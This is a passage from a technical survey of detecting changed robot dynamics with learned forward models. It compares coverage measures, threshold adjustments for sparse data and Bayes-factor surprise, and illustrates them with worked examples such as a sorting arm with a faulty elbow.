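For example, if a trial update on a pair raises its probability from 0.0010 to 0.0011, the estimated count is about ten visits. The detector has to make a trial update for every pair it checks, and the count depends on how the probability model generalises. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all elbow postures will give a fairly high count for a posture the arm never took.

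A kernel count is simpler. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust Your Data*, define an effective sample size

$$n_{\text{eff}}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_h\big((s,a)-(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

where N is now the number of training pairs and the kernel K gives each one a weight that shrinks with its distance. If K is one for an exact match and zero otherwise, this is the ordinary visit count. Dividing the sum by N, with a kernel that integrates to one, gives a kernel density estimate. Both require a pass over the whole training set at every step unless the engineer uses a faster search.

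The bandwidth h determines what counts as nearby. As h increases from near zero, the share of new pairs that look covered rises from none to all. Li and colleagues prove an error bound with a term proportional to σ/√n_eff, which shrinks as the count n_eff grows. The bound has no term for the bias from averaging neighbours whose true outcomes differ, so a wide kernel can make a prediction look better supported than it is.

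Densities also mean little without a reference point. In *Disentangling Uncertainties by Learning Compressed Data Representation*, An, Hou and Du (2025) compare the kernel density at (s, a) with the mean and standard deviation of the densities in the dataset, then convert the result to a score between zero and one. A pair with average density scores 0.5, and one whose density is a standard deviation lower scores 0.73. This score makes up half of their estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The other half comes from a network trained to recognise whole transitions, which they run on candidate next states, so they don't need the real outcome.

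Distance to the k-th nearest training pair avoids the choice of bandwidth, though it requires a choice of k. A variant in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) averages the distances to all k nearest pairs:

$$U(s,a)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in NN_k(s,a)} d\big((s,a),(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

The distance also gives a density estimate. If R is the distance to the k-th neighbour among m training pairs with D coordinates each, then

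$$\hat p(s,a)=\frac{k\,\Gamma(D/2+1)}{m\,\pi^{D/2}R^{D}}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is k/m, the fraction of the data in a ball of radius R, divided by the volume of that ball. The exponent makes the estimate very volatile. In Pusher's 27 dimensions, doubling the distance divides the density by 134 million, which is a good reason to work with the distance or its logarithm instead.

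The engineer has to keep the training set in memory and search it at every step. Qiao and colleagues use FAISS, a library for fast nearest-neighbour search. Choosing a distance measure is harder. If the log records the elbow's angle in degrees and the hand's position in metres, Euclidean distance depends almost entirely on the elbow. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread helps, but it gives a coordinate that has no effect on the motion the same weight as one that has a large effect. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes Euclidean distance as usually a bad choice and instead measures distance in a representation learned by a forward model.

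The same distance can also correspond to very different errors. Li and colleagues discard a simulated pair if no real pair lies within a certain radius, but they enlarge that radius as training goes on because a better model is accurate further from its data.

### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process treats the unknown average outcome as a random function. Its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the outcomes at two state-action pairs vary together. After training on a set of pairs X, the remaining variance at a new pair x is

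$$v(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,\big[K+\sigma^2 I\big]^{-1}k(X,x)$$

where K contains the kernel values between all training pairs and σ² is the noise variance. The recorded outcomes do not appear in the formula. Like leverage in linear regression, v(x) depends only on where the training data lie, once the engineer has fixed the kernel and the noise variance. It is small near the data and rises to k(x,x), the variance before any training, far from them.

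The matrix is the main computational burden. The 9,000 Cartpole transitions give it 81 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle, but a million transitions would give it a trillion. Approximations exist for larger datasets. An and colleagues list computational complexity among the drawbacks of existing methods, including Gaussian processes.

The reliability of the variance also depends on the kernel. A smooth kernel implies that nearby state-action pairs have similar outcomes, so v(x) can be tiny on both sides of a hard contact, where the outcome jumps. Engineers usually choose the kernel's width by fitting it to the training outcomes, and a width that suits the practised movements may be much too wide for the far bin.

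### Two pairs ranked in opposite orders

In this example, the arm never visited the pairs C and D. The training set contains one recording at a distance of 0.1 from C and 50 recordings of the same pair at a distance of 0.2 from D. All other recordings are far from both. The kernel count and the Gaussian process use the weight exp(−r²/0.08) at distance r, a bell curve with a bandwidth of 0.2 and a prior variance of one.

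| Measure | Pair C | Pair D | Better covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training pair | 0.1 | 0.2 | C |
| Kernel count | 0.88 | 30.3 | D |
| Gaussian-process variance, noise variance 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.63 | C |
| Gaussian-process variance, noise variance 2 | 0.74 | 0.65 | D |

Setting k to 5 reverses the first row, because C's fifth-nearest neighbour is far away while D's is still at 0.2. The Gaussian process shows why the measures conflict. When the noise is small, one recording determines the outcome at the place where the arm made it. Another 49 recordings there add almost nothing, and the remaining uncertainty is about how much the outcome changes between that place and the new pair, so the closer recording is worth more. When the noise is large, a single recording is unreliable wherever it is, and the average of 50 is better even from further away.

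Counts therefore suit machines with noisy outcomes. Distances are more suitable when a machine's response varies with posture but is almost the same every time in a given posture. Many simulated robots are close to deterministic, which favours distances. A real gripper handling loose parts may need both measures.

### Ensemble disagreement

Engineers who already have an ensemble of forward models, as in PEDM, can get a coverage estimate from it at almost no extra cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for M models with predictions f̂ₘ:

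$$\mu(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat f_m(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big\|^2$$

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the models converge to the same predictions where there are data and disagree elsewhere. Disagreement has an advantage over distance from the training data when a coordinate has no effect on the motion. The models can learn to ignore that coordinate, so an unusual value need not cause disagreement.

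But the models can share a bias and so agree on a wrong prediction in a sparse region. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a theorem that gives conditions under which the variance across its models stays above a positive minimum outside the training data. Under those conditions the signal would not vanish, though it would not necessarily grow in step with the error.

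In 2023, Haider and colleagues tried using the variance of PEDM's 1,000 candidate next states as an anomaly score, without comparing the candidates with the real outcome. This score had AUROCs of 0.49 on Cartpole, 0.70 on HalfCheetah, 0.74 on Pusher and 0.48 on Reacher, below the usual PEDM score on every task. They conjecture that the networks often make similar, overconfident and wrong predictions in anomalous states.

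The conjecture isn't needed for Cartpole, where the pole stays in familiar states, so a score that ignores the outcome has nothing to detect even if it measures coverage perfectly. Reacher is more troubling because the distance to the nearest training states had an AUROC of 0.78 there under severe disturbances, which suggests that the arm did reach unfamiliar states and that the variance failed to detect them. However, the variance of all the candidates also includes each network's estimate of the noise, which could have masked a rise in disagreement.

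### Does disagreement track the error?

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared disagreement with actual error in the published forward model of a four-legged robot, an ensemble of five predictors, using ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relation. Disagreement also tracked error better than the size of the predicted movement did. Movement size is a useful baseline because fast movements tend to have large errors and measuring it requires no ensemble.

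The disagreement was far smaller than the actual error, though. For one-step forecasts, which PEDM uses, the error was 8.3 times as large as the disagreement. Only 16% of errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68% expected from a well-calibrated normal distribution. An alarm set at three of these standard deviations would go off constantly on a healthy robot.

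This is probably partly because each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they can differ only in how they map the same internal state to a prediction. In Singh's own ensembles, training the networks separately narrowed the gap between disagreement and error by a factor of 1.8 at 100 steps, although separate networks also have more parameters in total. Some gap remained, perhaps because the separate networks still shared a bias.

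All of these recordings come from one robot walking with one gait on flat ground, and nobody recorded which of them the published model was trained on. The high rank correlation therefore shows little about sparse regions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested sparse regions more directly on a simulated running cheetah, using five separately trained models that predict features of camera images. The models' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error near the trained policy's behaviour, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, under random behaviour. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the policy.

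This is a serious problem when disagreement is used to estimate the size of the error in a sparse region, but less so when it is only used to tell whether the region is sparse. Disagreement could be higher everywhere under random behaviour and still fail to rank those cases against each other, and a correlation within one group can't rule that out.

Distance from the training data did not do better. An equal mix of disagreement and a distance score had helped slightly on the first set of models, so Vakalis settled on that mix and applied it unchanged to two other kinds of model. The test cases again ranged from near the policy's behaviour to far from it.

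| Rank correlation with error | TD-MPC2 models | LeWorldModel models |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Equal mix | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Distance alone | 0.52 | 0.14 |

These results seem to contradict Qiao and colleagues, who report that their distance measure estimates uncertainty more accurately than ensembles do. But their method includes the predicted next state in its search, and they tested it on standard offline datasets, whereas Vakalis measured distance between learned features on a single task. It is safest for an engineer to check a coverage measure on her own model before relying on it.

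Ensemble disagreement can also be misleading in long forecasts. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied the forward model behind the Dreamer algorithms, which predicts in a compressed internal space. When they let it predict many steps ahead from an unfamiliar state, its predicted path drifted back towards regions with plenty of training data. Disagreement then fell while the prediction moved further from the real robot's motion. An ensemble that predicted the physical state directly became unstable instead, and its disagreement stayed high.

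A detector that predicts 16 steps ahead, like the one Domberg and Schildbach built on DreamerV3, should therefore measure coverage at states the robot has actually reached, not along the imagined path. Berger and colleagues consider disagreement reliable for single steps, but their experiments don't test this independently because they used disagreement to pick the unfamiliar starting states.

### Low density without high error

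Even a perfect density estimate would not predict the model's error, because the error also depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to data between 0 and 1. If the true response is a straight line, the prediction at 2 is almost exact even though there are no data nearby. If the true response jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, the best line passes through 0.5 there, so its predictions just to either side of the midpoint are wrong by about half the jump, and adding more data does not fix this.

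The start-up phase in Haider and colleagues' tests is a real example of low density with little extra error. The density and distance baselines scored its normal steps as more anomalous than the later, disturbed steps, and their AUROCs under minor disturbances on Cartpole were between 0.23 and 0.29.

A short start-up phase probably can't fully explain an AUROC of 0.23. Suppose a disturbance is equally likely to begin at any step and start-up takes the first tenth of the episode. If every start-up step scored higher than every later one and the scores were otherwise uninformative, the AUROC would fall only to 0.41. For the AUROC to fall to 0.23, the scores would have to keep falling through much of the episode, perhaps as the pole slowly settles. Either way, these baselines were responding to how often the machine had been in a state, which need not be related to whether its dynamics had changed.

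*Beyond Penalization* (2026) relies on the same gap between density and error. Its offline reinforcement learning method uses a forward model to judge actions missing from the dataset, and the paper argues that a well-trained model predicts reliably enough for actions that are only moderately unusual. The resulting policy was consistently worse when the model had been trained for 10,000 or 20,000 steps instead of the full 100,000. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the policy's performance, not the prediction error at each distance from the data. But it does show that, for the operator, coverage depends on the model as well as the dataset, because two models trained on the same recordings can differ greatly in how far beyond them they remain accurate.

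The opposite case is high density with high error. In a familiar grasp, for example, coverage is excellent by every count and distance measure, but the forward model may still fail to predict the moment of contact.

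## Adjusting a single alarm for coverage

An engineer with an estimate of coverage can use it before the alarm goes off. She can divide the prediction error by the error expected at that level of coverage, decline to judge where the data are thin, or set different thresholds for different regions. She can also compare the model's prediction with the one it would have made before it had any data. Each method works on a single transition, so the arm doesn't have to repeat the movement that produced the error.

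### Dividing the error by its expected size

Let v(x) be the epistemic variance at a state-action pair x, meaning the squared model error to expect on average at pairs with similar coverage. If the dynamics have not changed, the expected squared prediction error is the noise variance σ²(x) plus v(x). Dividing by this sum gives the variance-standardised error:

$$z^2=\frac{|y-\hat f(x)|^2}{\sigma^2(x)+v(x)}$$

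If the variances σ² and v are both correct, z² averages one over pairs whose dynamics have not changed. A shift of size d raises that average to 1 + d²/(σ² + v), so the same shift is harder to detect where v is large.

In the earlier example, the dynamics had shifted by 0.5 at the well-covered pair A, while the model was wrong by 0.5 at pair B, where the dynamics had not changed. At A, v is almost zero. At B, suppose an error of 0.5 is typical for so little data, so v is 0.25.

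| Case | Expected squared error | Divided by noise variance | Divided by total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.26 | 26 | 26 |
| Pair B | 0.26 | 26 | 1 |
| Pair B after an offsetting shift | 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Noisy contact | 0.26 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the noise variance is enough to excuse the noisy contact, but pair B needs the epistemic term as well.

An ensemble like PEDM supplies both terms. If network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², the total variance for one coordinate is

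$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

where μ̄ is the average of the means. Only the total matters here. If the networks' shared error inflates the noise estimate instead of the disagreement, as in the example of Jiménez and colleagues, the standardised error still falls.

Suppose the engineer accepts false alarms on 5% of unchanged transitions, and that errors at pairs like B follow a normal distribution with variance 0.26. The alarm then sounds when z exceeds 1.96 in either direction, which corresponds to an error above 0.2 at A or 1.0 at B. A real shift of 0.5 sets it off about 99.9% of the time at A but only about 17% of the time at B. A shift must be about 0.28 at A or 1.43 at B to be caught 80% of the time.

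The 5% at B is an average over many pairs with similar coverage. At B, where the model is off by 0.5, a healthy arm would almost never exceed the limit of 1.0. At another pair where the model is off by 1.2, a healthy arm would exceed the limit about 98% of the time. If the far bin is at such a pair, the operator will get a false alarm on nearly every reach.

For several coordinates, the standardised error becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the predicted covariance matrix so that correlated coordinates don't count twice. If the predicted normal distribution is correct, this distance follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coordinates (Marques and Berenson, 2024, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*). The 5% limit is 3.84 for one coordinate and 31.4 for twenty. Adding coordinates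 makes a fault in only one of them harder to detect. If pair A had twenty independent coordinates and only the elbow had shifted, the test would catch the shift a little under 90% of the time instead of 99.9%.

### Reporting that the data are too thin

With a gate, the detector checks coverage before it checks the outcome. If coverage is too low, it reports "too little data to say", whatever the error. Otherwise it reports "normal" or "changed". The operator lets the arm carry on if the report is "normal", sends for a technician if it is "changed", and has someone record more reaches at low speed if there is too little data.

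The smallest shift worth catching determines where to put the gate. Suppose the engineer wants to catch a shift of 0.5 at least 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. The total standard deviation can then be at most 0.5/2.8, or about 0.18. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.01 from the total variance gives a maximum epistemic variance of about 0.022. Pair A is well within this limit, but pair B, at 0.25, exceeds it. In a model that is just a table of averages, a single training visit is enough to pass, because it leaves an epistemic variance of 0.01. There is no such simple count for neural networks, so the engineer has to rely on whichever coverage estimate she has tested.

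A strict gate also discards errors that a healthy arm is unlikely to produce. A shift of 2.0 at pair B would exceed the standardised limit about 97% of the time, yet the gate would still report too little data. A softer rule computes the standardised error everywhere and reports "changed" whenever the error exceeds the limit. Otherwise, it reports "normal" only at pairs where the detector had a good chance of detecting the smallest shift that matters, and "too little data" elsewhere. This seems the better design if the variances are right, since the absence of an alarm at pair B is weak evidence that the motor works.

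The softer rule needs epistemic variances of the right size, whereas a strict gate only needs them to rank sparsely covered pairs above well-covered ones. Singh's measurements on the walking robot favour the strict gate. The ensemble's disagreement ranked the errors well but was far too small, so an engineer could have used it to sort pairs but not to standardise errors.

Both rules have trouble after a fault has pushed the machine into states with little training data. In Haider and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, for example, a gate that evaluated each step separately might report "changed" once or twice and then "too little data" for the rest of the episode, just as the fault became dangerous. The detector should therefore keep showing an early "changed" report until someone clears it.

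### A threshold for each region

The engineer can record how large the errors normally are in each part of the state-action space instead of estimating variances. Marques and Berenson do this with conformal prediction, which sets limits by ranking past errors and requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Their forward model predicts a normal distribution for the next state, and they score each transition by its Mahalanobis distance from that prediction.

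One method splits a set of calibration transitions into two parts. It fits a decision tree to the first part, dividing the state-action space into boxes (leaves) within which the scores are similar. It then uses the second part to find a limit for each leaf that at most a chosen share of new scores should exceed, and scales the model's predicted covariance to match. To turn this into a detector, one would raise an alarm when a score exceeds the limit for its leaf.

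The calculation includes the next, unseen score and conservatively treats it as infinite. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit is the 95% point of the set containing the n calibration scores and this infinite one. If a leaf has fewer than 19 calibration transitions, the 95% point is infinite, so no error can trigger an alarm there. A 1% rate requires at least 99 transitions per leaf.

Marques and Berenson tested the method on a simulated point mass that moves around a plane with momentum. In slippery patches, its velocity and commands had 1.3 times their normal effect on its motion. The target was for the predicted regions to contain the true next state at least 90% of the time. For the first step, the calibrated regions met this target both on and off the slippery patches, while the uncalibrated model's regions fell well short of it on the patches. In a planning test with 30 runs on each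 of four courses, the calibrated planner collided in at most 3% of runs on any course, and the uncalibrated planner collided in 30% to 83%.

These results are good for planning, but a detector would need different calibration data. Marques and Berenson collect theirs in the deployment environment, including the slippery patches, because planning has to account for the model's error there, whatever the cause. A detector calibrated this way would treat the slippery patches as normal. The engineer would have to record the calibration transitions while she knew the arm was healthy, including enough of them at the far bin.

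The guarantee also holds only on average within each leaf. If 2% of a leaf's transitions come from an outstretched arm, the detector could raise a false alarm on all of these and on 3% of the others, and the leaf's overall false-alarm rate would still be 4.9%. Smaller leaves reduce this problem, but each contains fewer calibration transitions. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no finite sample can give an exact guarantee at every state-action pair, except with a region that contains every possible outcome, and a detector using such a region would never raise an alarm.

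### A threshold for each time step

Mittag and colleagues adjust for the time since the episode began. Their detector, ACTI, starts from the complaint that a large forward error may only mean that a transition is hard to predict. It therefore adds a reverse model, which predicts the previous state from the next one. A transition that is hard to predict forwards should also be hard to predict backwards, so the difficulty ought to cancel when ACTI subtracts one log-likelihood from the other. It then compares the difference iₜ with its normal value at that step:

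$$z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

The mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) come from 20 undisturbed episodes, and the final score is the average of z over the last 20 steps.

Mittag and colleagues compared calibrating each time step separately with using one mean and one standard deviation for the whole episode. Across six simulated tasks at medium severity, separate calibration raised AUROC by 0.009 and shortened the detection delay by about 16 steps, to about six. The AUROC gain may be small because they compare each disturbed score with an undisturbed one from the same time step, which already removes most of the normal drift. The delay is probably a better guide to what an operator would notice. A single threshold has to be high enough for the phases that are hard to predict, so a fault that starts in an easy phase can go unnoticed for longer.

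The same adjustment would help with Domberg and Schildbach's ball-carrying arm, where the model's error was larger during a normal grasp than after the elbow fault. A limit based on the normal error late in the episode would have caught the fault without stopping the arm during the grasp.

The reverse model was unnecessary. A forward-only version with the same calibration and averaging was about two steps faster, and its AUROC was not significantly different. Mittag and colleagues recommend this version and suggest that calibrating each step had already removed much of the difficulty that the reverse model was supposed to cancel.

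The time step is a good substitute for coverage only while every episode follows roughly the same course. If the sorting arm always reaches for a near bin, it is in about the same posture at step 40 of every episode, and the normal error at that step is a sensible reference. When the foreman moves the bin, the arm is somewhere else at step 40 and the reference no longer applies. Calibration by time step can therefore prevent false alarms in hard phases of a familiar routine, but not false alarms caused by a new routine.

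### Adding unfamiliarity to the score

Mittag and colleagues also tried a hybrid that gives equal weight to ACTI and an occupancy score, a direct measure of unfamiliarity. The occupancy score is the Mahalanobis distance of the current state and action from the average of the clean training data. The hybrid took 4.7 steps longer than ACTI to detect a disturbance, and its AUROC was 0.001 lower, a difference too small to matter. It scored higher than ACTI on only one of the six tasks, a swinging two-link arm called Acrobot (0.966 against 0.951).

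The hybrid uses coverage information in the opposite way from the methods above. It adds the occupancy score, so unfamiliarity counts as further evidence that something is wrong. If a healthy arm makes a large error at the far bin, the hybrid scores it as more anomalous than the same error in a familiar posture. A detector that corrects for thin coverage would lower the score at the far bin. The experiment did not include such a detector, so it does not show that coverage information is useless.

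The test conditions would probably have hidden the benefit of discounting scores in unfamiliar states. The undisturbed episodes came from the usual policy in the usual environment, so they offered few chances for a discount to prevent false alarms. The disturbed episodes often included unfamiliar states, where a discount would have lowered scores that should have been high.

### Recalibrating after deployment

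A threshold that looks sensible on recorded data can fail as soon as the machine runs. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored a simulated seven-joint arm that grasps and lifts a cube. They fitted five forward networks to transitions from normal operation and set an alarm threshold from the errors on recorded data. When the arm then ran with nothing changed, the error exceeded this threshold on more than 98% of steps.

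The errors during these runs were five to ten times as large as the recorded ones. Kumar and colleagues explain that a running controller produces state-action pairs that differ from the transitions they had sampled. They seem to be describing a visitation shift, which can't fully explain the gap because the recorded transitions also came from running the trained controller. The recorded errors may have been too small partly because the networks had been fitted to the same data.

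Their remedy is to set the alarm threshold at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors from 300 steps of normal operation. With this threshold, the alarm sounded on fewer than 1% of normal steps and on 12.4% of steps when they changed the dynamics, for example by doubling the mass of the cube. That is a small share, but a heavier cube affects the dynamics only while the arm is gripping or holding it. The controller responded to each alarm by weakening its commands. Together with a separate correction for noisy sensors, this raised the success rate with the heavier cube from 72.4% to 84.2%.

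Kumar and colleagues call the alarm score "epistemic", but it is the error of the ensemble's average prediction. It does not include the disagreement between the networks or any other term for coverage. A single threshold applies to every state and action, so if pairs A and B both produce an error of 0.5, either both raise an alarm or neither does. The run-time calibration only moves this threshold. If the 300 calibration steps happened to include some sparse pairs, and the 95th percentile rose to 0.4, the threshold would be 0.6 and the detector would catch the shift at pair A only about 16% of the time.

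TRIAGE does separate sensor noise from a mismatch in the dynamics. Its networks learn to predict the same outcome from clean and from artificially noisy observations, so noise alone should not raise their error much. With noisy sensors, the dynamics alarm went off on 1.8% of steps. A second alarm measures how far each observation lies from the average of the normal data, and TRIAGE treats a large distance as a sign of corrupted sensors. A healthy arm in an unfamiliar posture would also be far from that average, so it would set off the second alarm, and TRIAGE would then try to clean up observations that were already correct.

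The same distance could serve as a rough measure of coverage, at least for states. With changed dynamics, the observation alarm went off on 6.1% of steps, close to its usual 4.8%. The dynamics alarm went off on 12.4%, so at least half of its alarms came on steps where the observation alarm did not go off. Many of those alarms probably reflected the changed physics. But the experiment never sent a healthy arm into a region with little training data, where a false alarm would look the same as a real one.

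### Bayes-factor surprise

The methods so far ask whether an outcome is unusual for the model. One can also ask whether a change would explain it any better. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, imagine a world in which a hidden parameter θ governs what an observer sees. At each step there is a small probability p_c that the world discards θ and draws a new one from a prior distribution π⁽⁰⁾. The rest of the time θ stays the same. The observer's current belief about θ, given everything seen so far, is π⁽ᵗ⁾. The Bayes-factor surprise of a new observation y is

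$$S=\frac{P(y;\pi^{(0)})}{P(y;\pi^{(t)})},\qquad P(y;\pi)=\int P(y\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The numerator is the probability of y if a change has just happened, and the denominator is its probability if nothing has changed.

For a forward model, θ can stand for the dynamics at one state-action pair and y for the next state. If the agent has never tried the pair and has learned nothing about it from elsewhere, its belief there is still the prior, so π⁽ᵗ⁾ = π⁽⁰⁾. The two integrals are then identical and S is exactly 1, whatever the outcome. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a change has just happened is

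$$\frac{mS}{1+mS},\qquad m=\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

which equals p_c when S is 1. The outcome leaves the probability of a change exactly where it was. Liakoni and colleagues show that an ideal learner uses this same quantity to decide how far to forget its old data and start again from the prior.

Suppose that before training, the belief about the average outcome at each pair was a normal distribution with variance 0.25, centred for simplicity on the value the model now predicts. At pair A, an outcome 0.5 away from the prediction is about 32,000 times as probable under the prior as under the current belief, so S is about 32,000. If changes occur once in 1,000 steps, the probability of a change rises to 97%. An outcome exactly as predicted gives S = 0.2, mild evidence that nothing has changed. If the agent never visited pair B, S is 1 there for both outcomes.

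Other measures of surprise don't have this property. Shannon surprise is the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability under the current belief, so it can be high at an untried pair simply because many outcomes are possible. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) distinguishes Bayesian surprise, which measures how much the observation changes the belief, from the Bayes-factor version, which measures how likely it is that the environment has changed. An outcome 0.5 from the prediction barely changes the belief at A, which rests on 400 visits, but changes it much more at B. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one, calculated without allowing for a shift, is about 0.03 at A and 1.6 at B, so an alarm based on Bayesian surprise would go off at B, the wrong pair.

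S equals 1 at untried pairs because Liakoni and colleagues assume that changed dynamics come from the same prior as the original ones. That assumption is debatable for a broken motor. If the elbow turned backwards at the far bin, a technician would suspect the wiring even without training data from that posture, because broken elbows turn backwards more often than healthy ones. To use that knowledge, the engineer would need a separate distribution for faulty dynamics, and S could then differ from 1 at untried pairs.

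S is also harder to compute for a neural network, which has no explicit prior and whose predictions at untried pairs change whenever it trains on other pairs. A Gaussian process is more convenient because its prediction returns to the prior far from the training data, which makes S approach 1 there without a special rule.

### Novelty and surprise in people

People seem to distinguish unfamiliarity from violated expectations in a similar way. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to find a route to a goal image through a hidden network of ten other images. Each of the ten had four grey disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another image or back to the same one. The volunteers had seen all the images beforehand but did not know how they were connected. Two of the fourteen volunteers quit, leaving twelve for the analysis.

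Each volunteer had to find the goal ten times. The first search took 118 clicks on average, but in the next four everyone needed fewer than 20. Xu and colleagues then swapped the positions of two images without telling anyone. The next search took 68 clicks on average, so the volunteers had to explore again but kept much of what they had learned.

Xu and colleagues measured novelty by how rarely a person had seen an image, regardless of whether they expected it. They measured surprise with the Bayes factor, using counts of how often each click had led to each image. If a person clicked disk a under image s and arrived at image s′, the estimated probability of that outcome is

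$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{C(s,a,s')+\epsilon}{C(s,a)+11\,\epsilon}$$

where the counts C fade after surprising events and ε is a small positive constant. The prior gives each of the eleven images a probability of 1/11. If the person has never clicked that disk, both counts are zero, the estimate is also 1/11, and S is 1. With ε at 0.1 and five earlier clicks that all led to the same image, S is about 0.11 if the sixth click leads there too and 5.5 if it leads elsewhere. The surprise values in the experiment fell into the same three groups, with the highest for connections that had changed, medium values for first-time clicks and the lowest for expected outcomes.

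The evidence about people comes from a comparison of thirteen models of how they chose their clicks. In one model, SurNoR, people explore by seeking novel images and learn faster after surprising ones. The others included models without one or both of these features and a model of random clicking. SurNoR explained the choices best, with a protected exceedance probability of 0.99. This is the probability that it describes more people than any other model does, after allowing for chance differences. Novelty mattered most in the first search, before anyone had found the goal, and surprise mattered most just after the swap. Brain recordings from ten of the volunteers also linked novelty and surprise to electrical signals with different timing.

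Twelve people is a small sample for a model with 18 adjustable parameters, though Xu and colleagues could identify the right model from simulated groups of the same size. The experiment shows that the two quantities can be separated in a world with 40 choices and no noise. It doesn't test whether S would work as an alarm on a robot, and nobody asked the volunteers whether they thought the network had changed. Because the prior was uniform, S always rose and fell with Shannon surprise, so we can't tell from this experiment which one the volunteers were using.

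### The price in missed faults

All four methods reduce false alarms in sparse regions by making the alarm less sensitive there. The table shows results for pairs A and B, with a shift of 0.5 as the fault. Errors at pairs like B again have a variance of 0.26 when the dynamics are unchanged. The Bayes-factor alarm goes off when a change is more likely than not.

| Rule | False alarms at A | Shift caught at A | False alarms at B | Shift caught at B |
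|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.3 | 0.3% | 98% | 56% | 71% |
| Standardised error | 5% | 99.9% | 5% | 17% |
| Local threshold with ample calibration data | 5% | 99.9% | 5% | 17% |
| Strict gate | 5% | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayes-factor surprise, one change in 1,000 steps | under 0.01% | 78% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed threshold catches most shifts at B only because it also raises an alarm on more than half of the healthy transitions there. The adjustments prevent false alarms that would lead a technician to dismantle a working elbow. But none of them can tell a healthy elbow from a failed one at B much better than the fixed threshold can, because the data needed to separate the two are missing, as explained in the argument about the two arms.

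Even the lower false-alarm rate depends on an accurate estimate of the epistemic variance. If the ensemble understates its typical error at B by the factor of 8.3 that Singh measured, it reports an epistemic standard deviation of 0.06 instead of 0.5. The standardised test, which should raise false alarms on 5% of healthy transitions, then raises them on about 65%. The strict gate lets pair B through because the reported variance is well below its limit. The Bayes-factor surprise of an error of 0.5 rises from 1 to about 1,400, which makes a change look more likely than not on a healthy arm.

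Local thresholds can still work despite this, because they depend on errors the engineer has measured on a healthy machine. Where she has these measurements, she can also use them to enlarge the ensemble's variances, but a correction factor from the near bins may not be right for the far one. In Vakalis's test of sparse regions, ensemble disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the size of the error, and multiplying every variance by the same number would not have changed that.

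## Separating the causes with more transitions

The operator can't tell from a single alarm at the far bin whether the motor is healthy, but an hour later the arm has made thousands more movements, many of them in postures that the training data cover well. She can compare these new transitions with the old ones. She can also have the arm make movements that would turn out differently under the two explanations.

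### Two classifiers

One such comparison needs no forward model. The engineer trains two classifiers to classify transitions as old or new. One receives the state, the action and the next state, (s, a, s′), while the other receives only (s, a). If the arm has started reaching for a new bin but its motors are healthy, the next state adds no information and the two classifiers should agree. If the elbow now responds differently, the classifier that receives the next state should be more accurate.

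Suppose both classifiers train on equal numbers of old and new transitions, and write q(new | ·) for the probability they assign to "new". By Bayes' rule, the odds from the best possible classifier equal a ratio of densities:

$$\frac{q(\text{new}\mid s,a,s')}{q(\text{old}\mid s,a,s')}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s,a,s')}{p_{\text{old}}(s,a,s')}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{old}}(s,a)}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,a)}{p_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)}$$

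The odds from the classifier without the outcome equal the visitation ratio, p_new(s,a)/p_old(s,a). Dividing the first odds by the second therefore cancels the visitation and leaves the dynamics. In terms of logits, which are the logarithms of the odds,

$$\operatorname{logit} q(\text{new}\mid s,a,s')-\operatorname{logit} q(\text{new}\mid s,a)=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,a)}{p_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)}$$

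If the numbers of old and new transitions differ, both odds gain the same constant factor, which cancels too.

Suppose both classifiers output 0.9 for a transition. Both odds are nine, so their ratio is one. The arm visits this state-action pair nine times as often as before, but the outcome is as likely as it used to be, which points to a visitation shift only. If the classifier that takes the outcome as input gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.5, the odds are nine and one, so their ratio is nine. The arm then visits the pair as often as before, but this outcome is nine times as likely under the new dynamics.

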